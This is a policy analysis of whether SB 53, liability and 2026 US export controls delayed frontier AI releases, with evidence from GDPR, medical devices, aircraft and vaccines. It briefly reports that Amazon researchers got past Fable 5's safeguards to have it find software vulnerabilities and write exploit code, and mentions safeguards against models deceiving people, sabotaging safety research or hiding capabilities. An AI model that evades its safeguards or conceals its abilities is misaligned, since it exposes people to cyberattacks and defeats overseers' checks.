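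### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute under SB 53 concerns a model that was released on time. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards at that risk level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

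OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report on the model, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general, who alone can sue under SB 53, told Fortune only that the office was committed to enforcing state law.

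If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could have obeyed SB 53 only by delaying the model, adding the safeguards before release, or openly weakening its framework first. It did none of these, so the law did not delay the release, and the case suggests that the penalty gives companies little reason to wait. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The larger deterrents are probably embarrassment and the chance that a future plaintiff will cite the violation as evidence of carelessness.

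If OpenAI is right, the case shows how much freedom developers have when they write their own conditions. A developer can comply with SB 53 by making a promise too vague to give anyone a clear reason to hold back a model.

### The gaps between record-setting models

By one simple measure, the best models have come out about as often since SB 53 took effect as they did before. Lists kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, show seven dates from March 25 to December 11, 2025 on which a model set a new record. Those dates were an average of 43.5 days apart. The seven dates from December 11, 2025 to September 3, 2026 were an average of 44.3 days apart, an increase of less than a day.

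The calculation could miss a substantial delay, so it supports defenders of reporting laws less than it appears to. If SB 53 had delayed every 2026 release by 30 days, most of the gaps between releases would have stayed the same, because the dates at both ends would have moved equally. Only the first gap would have grown, since it started in December, before the law applied. Averaged over six gaps, those 30 days would add only five days, which slightly faster research could easily offset. The calculation is better at detecting a delay that grows from one model to the next, which nobody expects a reporting duty to cause.

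Six gaps are also too few to detect a small change in the average. If records arrive as irregularly as random events do, chance could plausibly explain any change of less than roughly 50 days.

Another problem is that the list includes only models that beat every earlier one. If a law delayed a model until a rival had overtaken it, the list would omit that model, and the data would miss the worst delays. The list also leaves out smaller models and companies, which critics of compliance costs worry about most.

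The calculation also lacks a control group. Much else changed in 2026, including the federal interventions in releases that the section after next describes, and nobody knows how often records would have been broken without SB 53. The calculation makes it unlikely that the law nearly halted frontier releases, but it can't show whether the law delayed them by a month or not at all.

### Late launches in Europe

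Europe allows a better comparison because companies often launch the same product elsewhere first. The product is already finished by then, so technical problems are less likely to explain the delay in Europe.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 114 days | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 27, 2023 | March 20, 2025 | 540 days | Mainly privacy |
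| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 9, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 81 days | None specified at launch |

Google did not need a license to release its chatbot Bard in the EU, but a regulator's unanswered questions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, delayed the launch. In June 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said Google had not yet given it an assessment of Bard's effect on privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU the following month, after adding privacy controls.

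Meta's delay was the longest. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused plans to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, and said it could offer them only a second-rate assistant without that data. Nine months later it launched its assistant in the EU, using a model it said it had not trained on EU users' data. This suggests that privacy law never made the launch impossible, though it may have made the product less attractive to Meta. Meta launched the assistant in Britain in October 2024, five months before the EU, even though Britain had kept very similar privacy rules after leaving the EU. How a regulator applies a law may matter as much as what the law requires.

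Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence on European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple argued that complying could force it to weaken users' security. But the first version of Apple Intelligence worked only in English, and the update that brought it to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Apple might have waited for some of those languages even without the law.

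Companies can also withhold a model without setting a release date. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, released in September 2024, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, and its licence for Llama 4 did the same in April 2025. Meta complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that its main concern was the GDPR's effect on training with Europeans' data, rather than the AI Act.

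The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have directly caused any of the delays in the table, because all four products had reached the EU before those duties began in August 2025. Critics who cite these products as evidence against AI reporting laws are describing the effects of privacy and competition law. Those laws limit what a company may do with people's data or dictate how it must design its products, and these requirements are harder to satisfy than a duty to publish a report.

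The delays still show that a law can keep a product from hundreds of millions of people for months without requiring a permit, particularly when the company is unsure what the law requires and the fine for a mistake is high. The fine for a serious breach of the GDPR can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, or $800 million for a company that earns $20 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act is closer to the GDPR, since the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue. If reporting duties do delay frontier models, they are therefore more likely to do so in Europe.

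A company's own explanation for a delayed release is weak evidence, because blaming regulation puts pressure on legislators and is less embarrassing than admitting that the product wasn't ready.

### What the GDPR did to new apps

The most striking evidence that a law can reduce innovation without requiring permits comes from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and compared how many entered and left before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

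The economists argue that losing half of new apps harms users, even though most apps attract little use. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the missing ones would have become popular. The economists modeled how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose among apps, then compared the long-run market with and without the GDPR. In the model, total app use and the benefit to users were both about a third lower with the law. The estimate doesn't include the value of the privacy people gained.

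The study has no clean comparison group, because the law applied to developers around the world who had European users. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that nothing else played a large part in the sharp change around May 2018. The estimate for users also depends on the economic model, while the fall in new apps was counted directly.

This is much stronger evidence than a few late launches, but it concerns a very different market. The GDPR applied to hobbyists and tiny companies, many of whom earned almost nothing from an app and could remove it. Frontier developers have too much invested in a finished model to abandon it over a report. The study gives a better reason not to extend the same duties to small developers, or to the many companies that build products on top of frontier models. It also measured whether apps appeared, not how late they were, so it can't be used to estimate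 how many days a reporting duty adds to a launch.

### Data that could settle the question

To measure a delay directly, researchers would need to know when each model could have been released without the law. A developer could record its planned release date, the date the model passed the company's own tests, and the date the last legally required document was ready. It would have to record the planned date before any delay, because afterwards it would have a motive to blame the law. For example, a company might plan to release a model on June 1, but finish its tests on June 5 and its transparency report on June 9, and release the model that day. Testing would have caused four days of delay and the report another four, unless the company would have written a similar report anyway.

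None of the official reports due in the next few years will contain these dates. The annual summaries that California must publish from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029 will cover safety incidents. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be better able to obtain the dates, because developers must give them any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The legislature could also require the auditors to record release schedules and publish only the average delay, to protect the companies' plans.

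Researchers could also compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after a law takes effect. If the larger developers' releases slipped by 20 days and the smaller ones' by 15, the law might have added about five days. There are probably too few frontier developers for this to work well, and a company's size affects its schedule in other ways.

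New York's January start date will provide limited evidence on whether reporting laws delay releases. The developers it covers already publish nearly the same reports in California, so any change in release schedules in 2027 would mostly reflect what New York adds: the company filing, the fee and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. If schedules stay the same, legislators could infer that those additions caused little delay, but they would learn very little about how much the first reporting law had caused.

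## Whether liability has delayed products in other industries and in AI

American courts have made companies pay for dangerous products for more than a century, so there is far more evidence about liability than about reporting laws for AI. Economists have compared firms, states and industries that faced different levels of liability. Most measured patents, research spending or new products, and few looked at release dates, so their studies are better evidence of whether liability prevents products than of whether it delays them.

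### Moderate and severe liability

In 1993 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance in the mid-1980s with what they spent on research. At the average level of liability, these costs were associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. At very high levels, more liability was associated with less research. A likely explanation is that a moderate threat of lawsuits encourages a company to design safer products, while a severe one makes it cheaper not to launch a product at all.

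The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because companies that invent more may also attract more lawsuits. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi acknowledges that causality is hard to establish. He is also more critical of liability than the 15% figure might suggest. He thinks courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, and points out that extra research isn't worth its cost if customers wouldn't pay for the added safety.

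Liability costs can be high enough to harm a small product even if its maker wins in court. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. According to Viscusi, that was about 14% of the device's annual sales of $11 million, and the company stopped selling it.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, economists at the University of Toronto and Harvard Business School, have since used better comparisons. Their 2016 paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, looked at American states that limited what juries could award patients for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. Patents on medical instruments fell to about 14% below the level the economists otherwise expected, with most of the fall coming after five years. They should have risen if liability had been holding back invention. Patents on other measuring and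 testing instruments did not fall in the same way.

They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely. With less to fear, doctors buy less of it, and inventors lose customers. The drop was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often. The number of highly valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, did not change significantly.

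These limits protected the doctors who used the devices, not the companies that made them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule on the liability of hospitals and banks that use models. If they have to pay for an AI system's mistakes, they have a reason to buy monitoring tools and better-tested models. That could reward a developer for spending longer on testing.

### Device makers that waited for lawsuits to end

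*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of delay. It tracks when 45 leading medical device companies applied to the FDA to sell new devices from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, its annual chance of applying to sell another of that type fell by about 40%, from roughly 37% to 22%. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

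The companies kept filing patents at the same rate and kept launching other types of device, so they seem to have postponed some launches without ceasing to invent. Lawyers often advise a company to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. A company may also want to learn what a court considers safe before it builds the next version. The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries.

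A company in trouble might launch fewer products even if nobody sued it, so Galasso and Luo controlled for recalls and injury reports. When they compared only very similar devices made by the same company, the estimated effect halved and became less certain. They also used a 2008 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to sue over the most strictly reviewed devices. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the change supported their original result.

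They also found a link between liability and reporting duties. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let some companies report injuries and malfunctions through a separate system, which eventually held 5.8 million reports that the public couldn't see. Reports in the public database were associated with more lawsuits, but hidden reports were not. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents could therefore delay later releases indirectly, if the state publishes the reports and lawyers use them to find clients. Keeping the reports confidential would avoid some of that delay.

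### Suppliers that left the implant market

Liability did much more damage to medical implants, where it fell on companies that supplied the raw materials. In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. The joints began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of plastic for each joint. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the jaw joints, won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

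DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of heart valves and artificial hips lost access to materials even though their products had nothing to do with jaw implants.

Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which had prompted most of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The fall was larger for American companies than for foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. That difference makes it less likely that the fall simply reflected weaker demand for implants. DuPont's patenting of plastics didn't fall, because it had many other customers.

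In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which let a supplier of implant materials leave a lawsuit early if it hadn't helped design, test or make the implant and its material wasn't defective. Courts already had similar rules, but a supplier might need years to benefit from them. Implant patenting recovered four or five years after the law passed. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, since implant makers had also been looking for new materials and buying more insurance.

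Patenting never rose above its old trend to make up for the missing years, so they conclude the inventions were lost rather than delayed. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though this doesn't fully account for injuries those devices might have caused.

### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

American companies sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Meanwhile, the industry's annual liability costs rose from $24 million to more than $200 million by 1992, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005). Cessna stopped making aircraft with piston engines in 1986. Piper, another leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1991. A third, Beech, studied 203 crashes and found that federal investigators had blamed none of them on its designs or manufacturing. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

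Aircraft can fly for decades, and their makers could face lawsuits over every one still in use. Cessna once had to defend a lawsuit over a 47-year-old aircraft. It kept spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits even while it made no piston-engine aircraft. But by stopping production, it avoided adding aircraft that people might sue over for the next 40 years.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Each replacement part had its own 18-year period. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that a typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, but about 80 in 2001. After the act passed, Cessna resumed producing piston-engine aircraft, and Piper recovered under a new name.

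Cessna's chairman had said that liability was the "sole reason" for closing the production lines. He was lobbying for the law at the time, so the company's decision to reopen them is better evidence than his statement. But liability can't explain the whole decline. Sales also suffered from a deep recession and very high interest rates in the early 1980s, and the economy was growing strongly when production resumed. The law probably helped revive production, but according to an encyclopedia article, *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, output stayed below the level of the 1970s and average prices kept rising.

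Delaying new aircraft also reduced safety. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, because people kept flying old aircraft instead of buying new ones. They attribute the fall in sales to liability, so their argument is weaker if the recession caused much of it. The same could happen with AI if fear of lawsuits delayed a safer model and left customers using its predecessor.

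Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok also found that an aircraft's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when it passed 18 years and its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The manufacturer couldn't have redesigned an aircraft it had sold 18 years earlier, so the change must have come from the people using it. Owners flew less at night and wore seat belts more often. Similarly, a business might supervise an AI agent more carefully if it had to pay part of the damages itself. The finding is less relevant to bystanders, who can do little to prevent an accident.

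### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, American parents began suing the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They claimed it had caused brain damage, but later research largely failed to support this claim. Manufacturers withdrew, and by the end of 1984 the vaccine was so scarce that federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. Its price rose from well under $1 a dose at the start of the decade to more than $11 in 1986.

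Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which limited manufacturers' liability and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without proof of fault. The immediate crisis passed, and companies introduced a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s. But the government also paid for many more children's vaccinations in those years, which made the market more attractive. Shortages of several childhood vaccines returned in 2001, although the liability protection remained in force.

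One study suggests that the protection may have encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies to increase vaccine use, including the 1986 law, were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies promoted vaccination directly, so the figure doesn't show how much the limit on liability contributed.

### When companies redesign and when they withdraw

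Experience in these industries suggests that companies facing liability improve a product if they can make it safer and still earn much more from it than they expect to pay in legal costs. They are more likely to withdraw if they earn little from a risky use, can't control that use, or have to spend heavily on legal defence even when they have done nothing wrong.

Galasso and Luo think liability could harm AI as it harmed implants. They expect the greatest damage where large companies supply many small ones, the small ones would go bankrupt after a serious accident, and nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a good contract. Frontier developers supply thousands of startups, so the comparison is reasonable. Suppose a developer sells $20,000 of access a year to a startup whose chatbot gives medical advice. If the chatbot injures patients, the startup goes bankrupt and the developer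 spends $2 million defending itself, the developer would need 100 years of sales to that startup to cover the bill.

The developer would probably respond by forbidding small companies to use its model for medical advice, or by making them buy insurance. It would have little reason to hold back the whole model, so this sort of liability is more likely to restrict how a frontier model is used than to delay its release.

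| | Plastic for implants | Small aircraft | Frontier model run online | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's income from a risky use | Tiny | Most of its business | Often small for one use, large overall | Often none |
| Supplier's control after sale or release | None | Little | High | Almost none |
| How long an old product can cause new injuries | Years | Decades | Until the developer retires it | Indefinitely |
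| Likely response to heavy liability | Stop supplying | Stop production | Restrict risky uses | Stop publishing, or publish weaker models |

Developers that run their models online are in a stronger position than DuPont was, because they keep control of the model and can charge more for risky uses. They can also afford much larger legal bills. DuPont's lawsuits cost it about $4 million a year, or 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

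Companies that publish their models' weights look much more like DuPont. A large company may earn nothing from a startup that uses its free model, but it would be the obvious one to sue if the startup went bankrupt. Like an aircraft maker, it could also face lawsuits over a very old product, since people can keep copies of the weights indefinitely. If liability drives any frontier developers out of a market, they will probably be the ones that publish weights. Dean Ball's warning about open weights therefore has better historical support than his broader objection to liability.

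Congress could help by letting publishers get lawsuits dismissed early, as it did for the makers of implant materials. But that law protected suppliers only if their material was not defective. A model that readily helps people make weapons is arguably defective, so a similar exemption might not cover the models that worry people most.

Many people harmed by AI will never sue, because they can't trace the harm to a developer. Frontier developers therefore probably still face liability at the low or moderate end of the range that Viscusi and Moore studied. One catastrophe, or a few very large verdicts, could quickly move them to the high end.

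Clearer standards might also reduce delay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that strict documentation rules for aviation software helped innovation by making liability more predictable. They don't measure the effect, but it would fit the behaviour of the device companies, which seem to have waited partly to learn what courts would accept. They also warn that following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. In a 1932 case, the court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one.

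### What chatbot lawsuits have changed

The clearest signs of liability affecting AI products come from lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. Around the time Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, the company announced new protections for minors, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

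In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company introduced parental controls the next month and began developing a system to estimate users' ages. In November, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of several of these cases, from ChatGPT. It said few people still chose the model, so the lawsuits may have had nothing to do with the decision.

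These companies also faced pressure from government. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the following month. The lawsuits are the most likely reason for Character Technologies' earliest changes, because the company announced them before the inquiry and the law. Its later ban on open-ended chat for minors could have been a response to the lawsuits, the inquiry or the law.

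The chatbot companies changed their products within days or weeks, whereas the device makers often waited for years. Changing software is much cheaper than redesigning an implant, and a chatbot company doesn't need the FDA's approval to sell the new version. The company also keeps serving the same users during the lawsuit, so every week without a safeguard risks another injury and claim.

Nearly all these changes restricted products that were already on sale. The closest thing to a delay was OpenAI's decision to postpone a feature that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It moved the launch from December 2025 to 2026 while it improved its ability to recognise minors. The Raine family had already accused OpenAI of failing to protect a minor, so a lawyer could easily have recommended the same delay, but OpenAI didn't attribute the decision to the lawsuits.

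No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed a frontier model for fear of a lawsuit. The pace of record-setting models didn't visibly slow after the Raine case either, though it is too irregular to reveal a delay of a few weeks.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. A company that said it had postponed a model for fear of being sued would be telling future plaintiffs that it knew the model was dangerous. It would do better to say it needed more time for safety testing, which might also be true. Its lawyers' advice would normally stay confidential. If a company settles, as Character Technologies and Google did with Garcia, the public may never see the internal documents that would explain its decisions.

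The Raine lawsuit could reveal more than most lawsuits about how liability affects release dates. The family alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week so that it could launch the model before a competing Google product. If the case goes to trial, internal messages may show whether anyone at OpenAI weighed the risk of lawsuits against the advantage of launching first. A large verdict based on this allegation could also make other developers delay releases to avoid similar damages.

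### A comparison between Britain and the EU

The EU's revised product liability rules, which Britain is not adopting, will soon allow a useful test of whether liability delays AI releases. The rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Researchers could compare how long after an American launch the same model reaches the EU and Britain, before and after that date. If EU launches went from 10 days behind British ones to 40 days behind, the new rules might have added about 30 days.

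Other European laws, including the AI Act, could cause the same change. But only individuals can claim under the product liability rules, so those rules should delay consumer chatbots more than tools for businesses. A longer wait for chatbots alone would point to liability rather than another cause. Researchers would also need to record any features removed for the European launch, because a company could release a chatbot on time by leaving out the functions most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

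## What happened when the US government controlled releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back two frontier models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, although no law required a permit to release them. Critics call this de facto licensing, which means controlling releases through pressure or legal powers created for other purposes. These delays are much easier to measure than the effects of reporting laws and lawsuits, which rarely show in a release schedule, because the companies said publicly when the restrictions began.

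The White House had started to influence access to frontier models in the spring, when it reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organisations. This can't have delayed their access by more than about two months, since the first group received the model in April and Anthropic announced an expansion in June.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of unreleased models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that national security agencies must first build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and that developers may then ask whether a model qualifies. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order rejects "an FDA for AI" but starts building the government test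 such an agency would need to determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The order's disclaimer about licensing says only that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory permit, so officials could still use another law to hold back a model. The Commerce Department did so ten days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order. That fairly describes the policy, but the department didn't breach the disclaimer.

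### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a government letter about both models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company that it would need permission to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable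 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone three days after launch.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

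News reports differ on how long the models were unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives roughly three. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Fable had returned around June 18 or 19, then withdrew the claim because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22.

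According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, so the public went without it for 19 days. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, but on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad.

| Model | Who had to wait | Restriction began | Access began or returned | Days |
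|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | Remaining partners | June 12 | July 1 at the earliest | At least 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | The general public | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

The intervention interrupted Fable's release and also narrowed it, because the model refused more requests when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

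The licence requirement may also affect later models. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department dropped it after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to let the government test models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before releasing them widely. It also promised computing power for government research. The government's testing will delay future releases only if it can't run alongside Anthropic's own testing.

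### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but the administration asked it to start with a small group of partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. Approving each customer would be very like issuing permits, whereas receiving a list would leave the choice of customers to OpenAI.

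On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the public got the model the next day, after a 13-day delay.

This is probably the best available measurement of how long a government intervention has delayed a frontier model, because OpenAI disclosed its original launch date. Altman posted on June 26 that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. He had some motive to blame the government for disappointing customers, but OpenAI gave the model to its partners that day, so it was evidently close to ready.

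Both delays were shorter than the 30 days of early access that the executive order allows. But developers can plan around a known review period, and these restrictions came too late for that. To complete a 30-day review by June 26, OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-5.6 by May 27, six days before Trump signed the order and more than two months before the government finished the framework.

### The export-control letter and Legion's lawsuit

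The government didn't publish the letter or say which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. Commerce has often sent them to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

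A letter covering every foreign national went much further. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Its connection to weapons of mass destruction is also unclear, because the reported concern was about finding flaws in software, and the government has not publicly explained how that would help anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

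Before the letter, another article in Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system for AI without statutory support, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Fable controls didn't test this prediction because they ended before any judge ruled on them.

Anthropic complied with the letter and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, a California company called Legion that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, and the company said losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcing it.

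Legion's case would have been difficult because the 2018 statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute altogether. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. On July 7, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The suit ended without a ruling on whether Commerce can use the same power again.

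Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion but negotiated instead of suing, which might have surprised the Supreme Court justices who thought that a business dependent on a licence would go to court if officials refused it. Negotiation restored Anthropic's product in less than three weeks, faster than most lawsuits. Bove adds that Anthropic had filed papers to sell shares to the public and that an open fight with the administration might have interfered with the sale. Fear of the government can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was already suing it over something else.

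### The separate dispute with the Pentagon

That lawsuit began after the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designations let the government keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts, but they did not stop the company from releasing a model to anyone else.

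On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She ruled on retaliation and due process, but did not decide whether the government can require a permit to release a model or whether the June export controls were lawful.

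A divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the two courts could disagree because the law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the other law covers interference by "any person", including the supplier itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The majority also found that the dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's public statements on AI safety.

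The Defense Department had skipped steps that the statute required before it could exclude a supplier. The appeals court excused this as "harmless error", meaning that it did not think the mistake had affected the outcome. This could matter to a future AI permit law, because any notice requirements and deadlines that Congress includes will do little to protect a developer if courts excuse officials who ignore them.

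Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's injunction against the first designation remained in force after the September ruling.

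### Whether defenders gained time

The best argument for the June restrictions is that they gave people time to repair vulnerable software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so even a few weeks' head start could help defenders.

This argument works reasonably well for GPT-5.6. A small group of partners had the model for 13 days before the public did. That is long enough to find and fix some serious flaws, though many organisations take longer to install a fix. How much the delay improved safety depends on what the partners fixed, and there is no public account of that.

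For Mythos 5, the argument works against the government. Only trusted defenders had the model when the letter arrived, and they lost access to it. Some American defenders could not use it for 14 days, and other partners waited longer. Any attacker who already had a different model could keep using it.

The case for withdrawing Fable depends on how dangerous Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

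Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It says that government researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this too is Anthropic's account. The government may have known something it couldn't disclose. It may also have worried less about this one technique than about what a more determined attacker could get from Fable. That would be a sensible worry, since Anthropic says that perfect protection against such techniques is probably impossible. But the same worry would apply to almost any powerful model with safeguards, and the government let Fable return without perfect protection.

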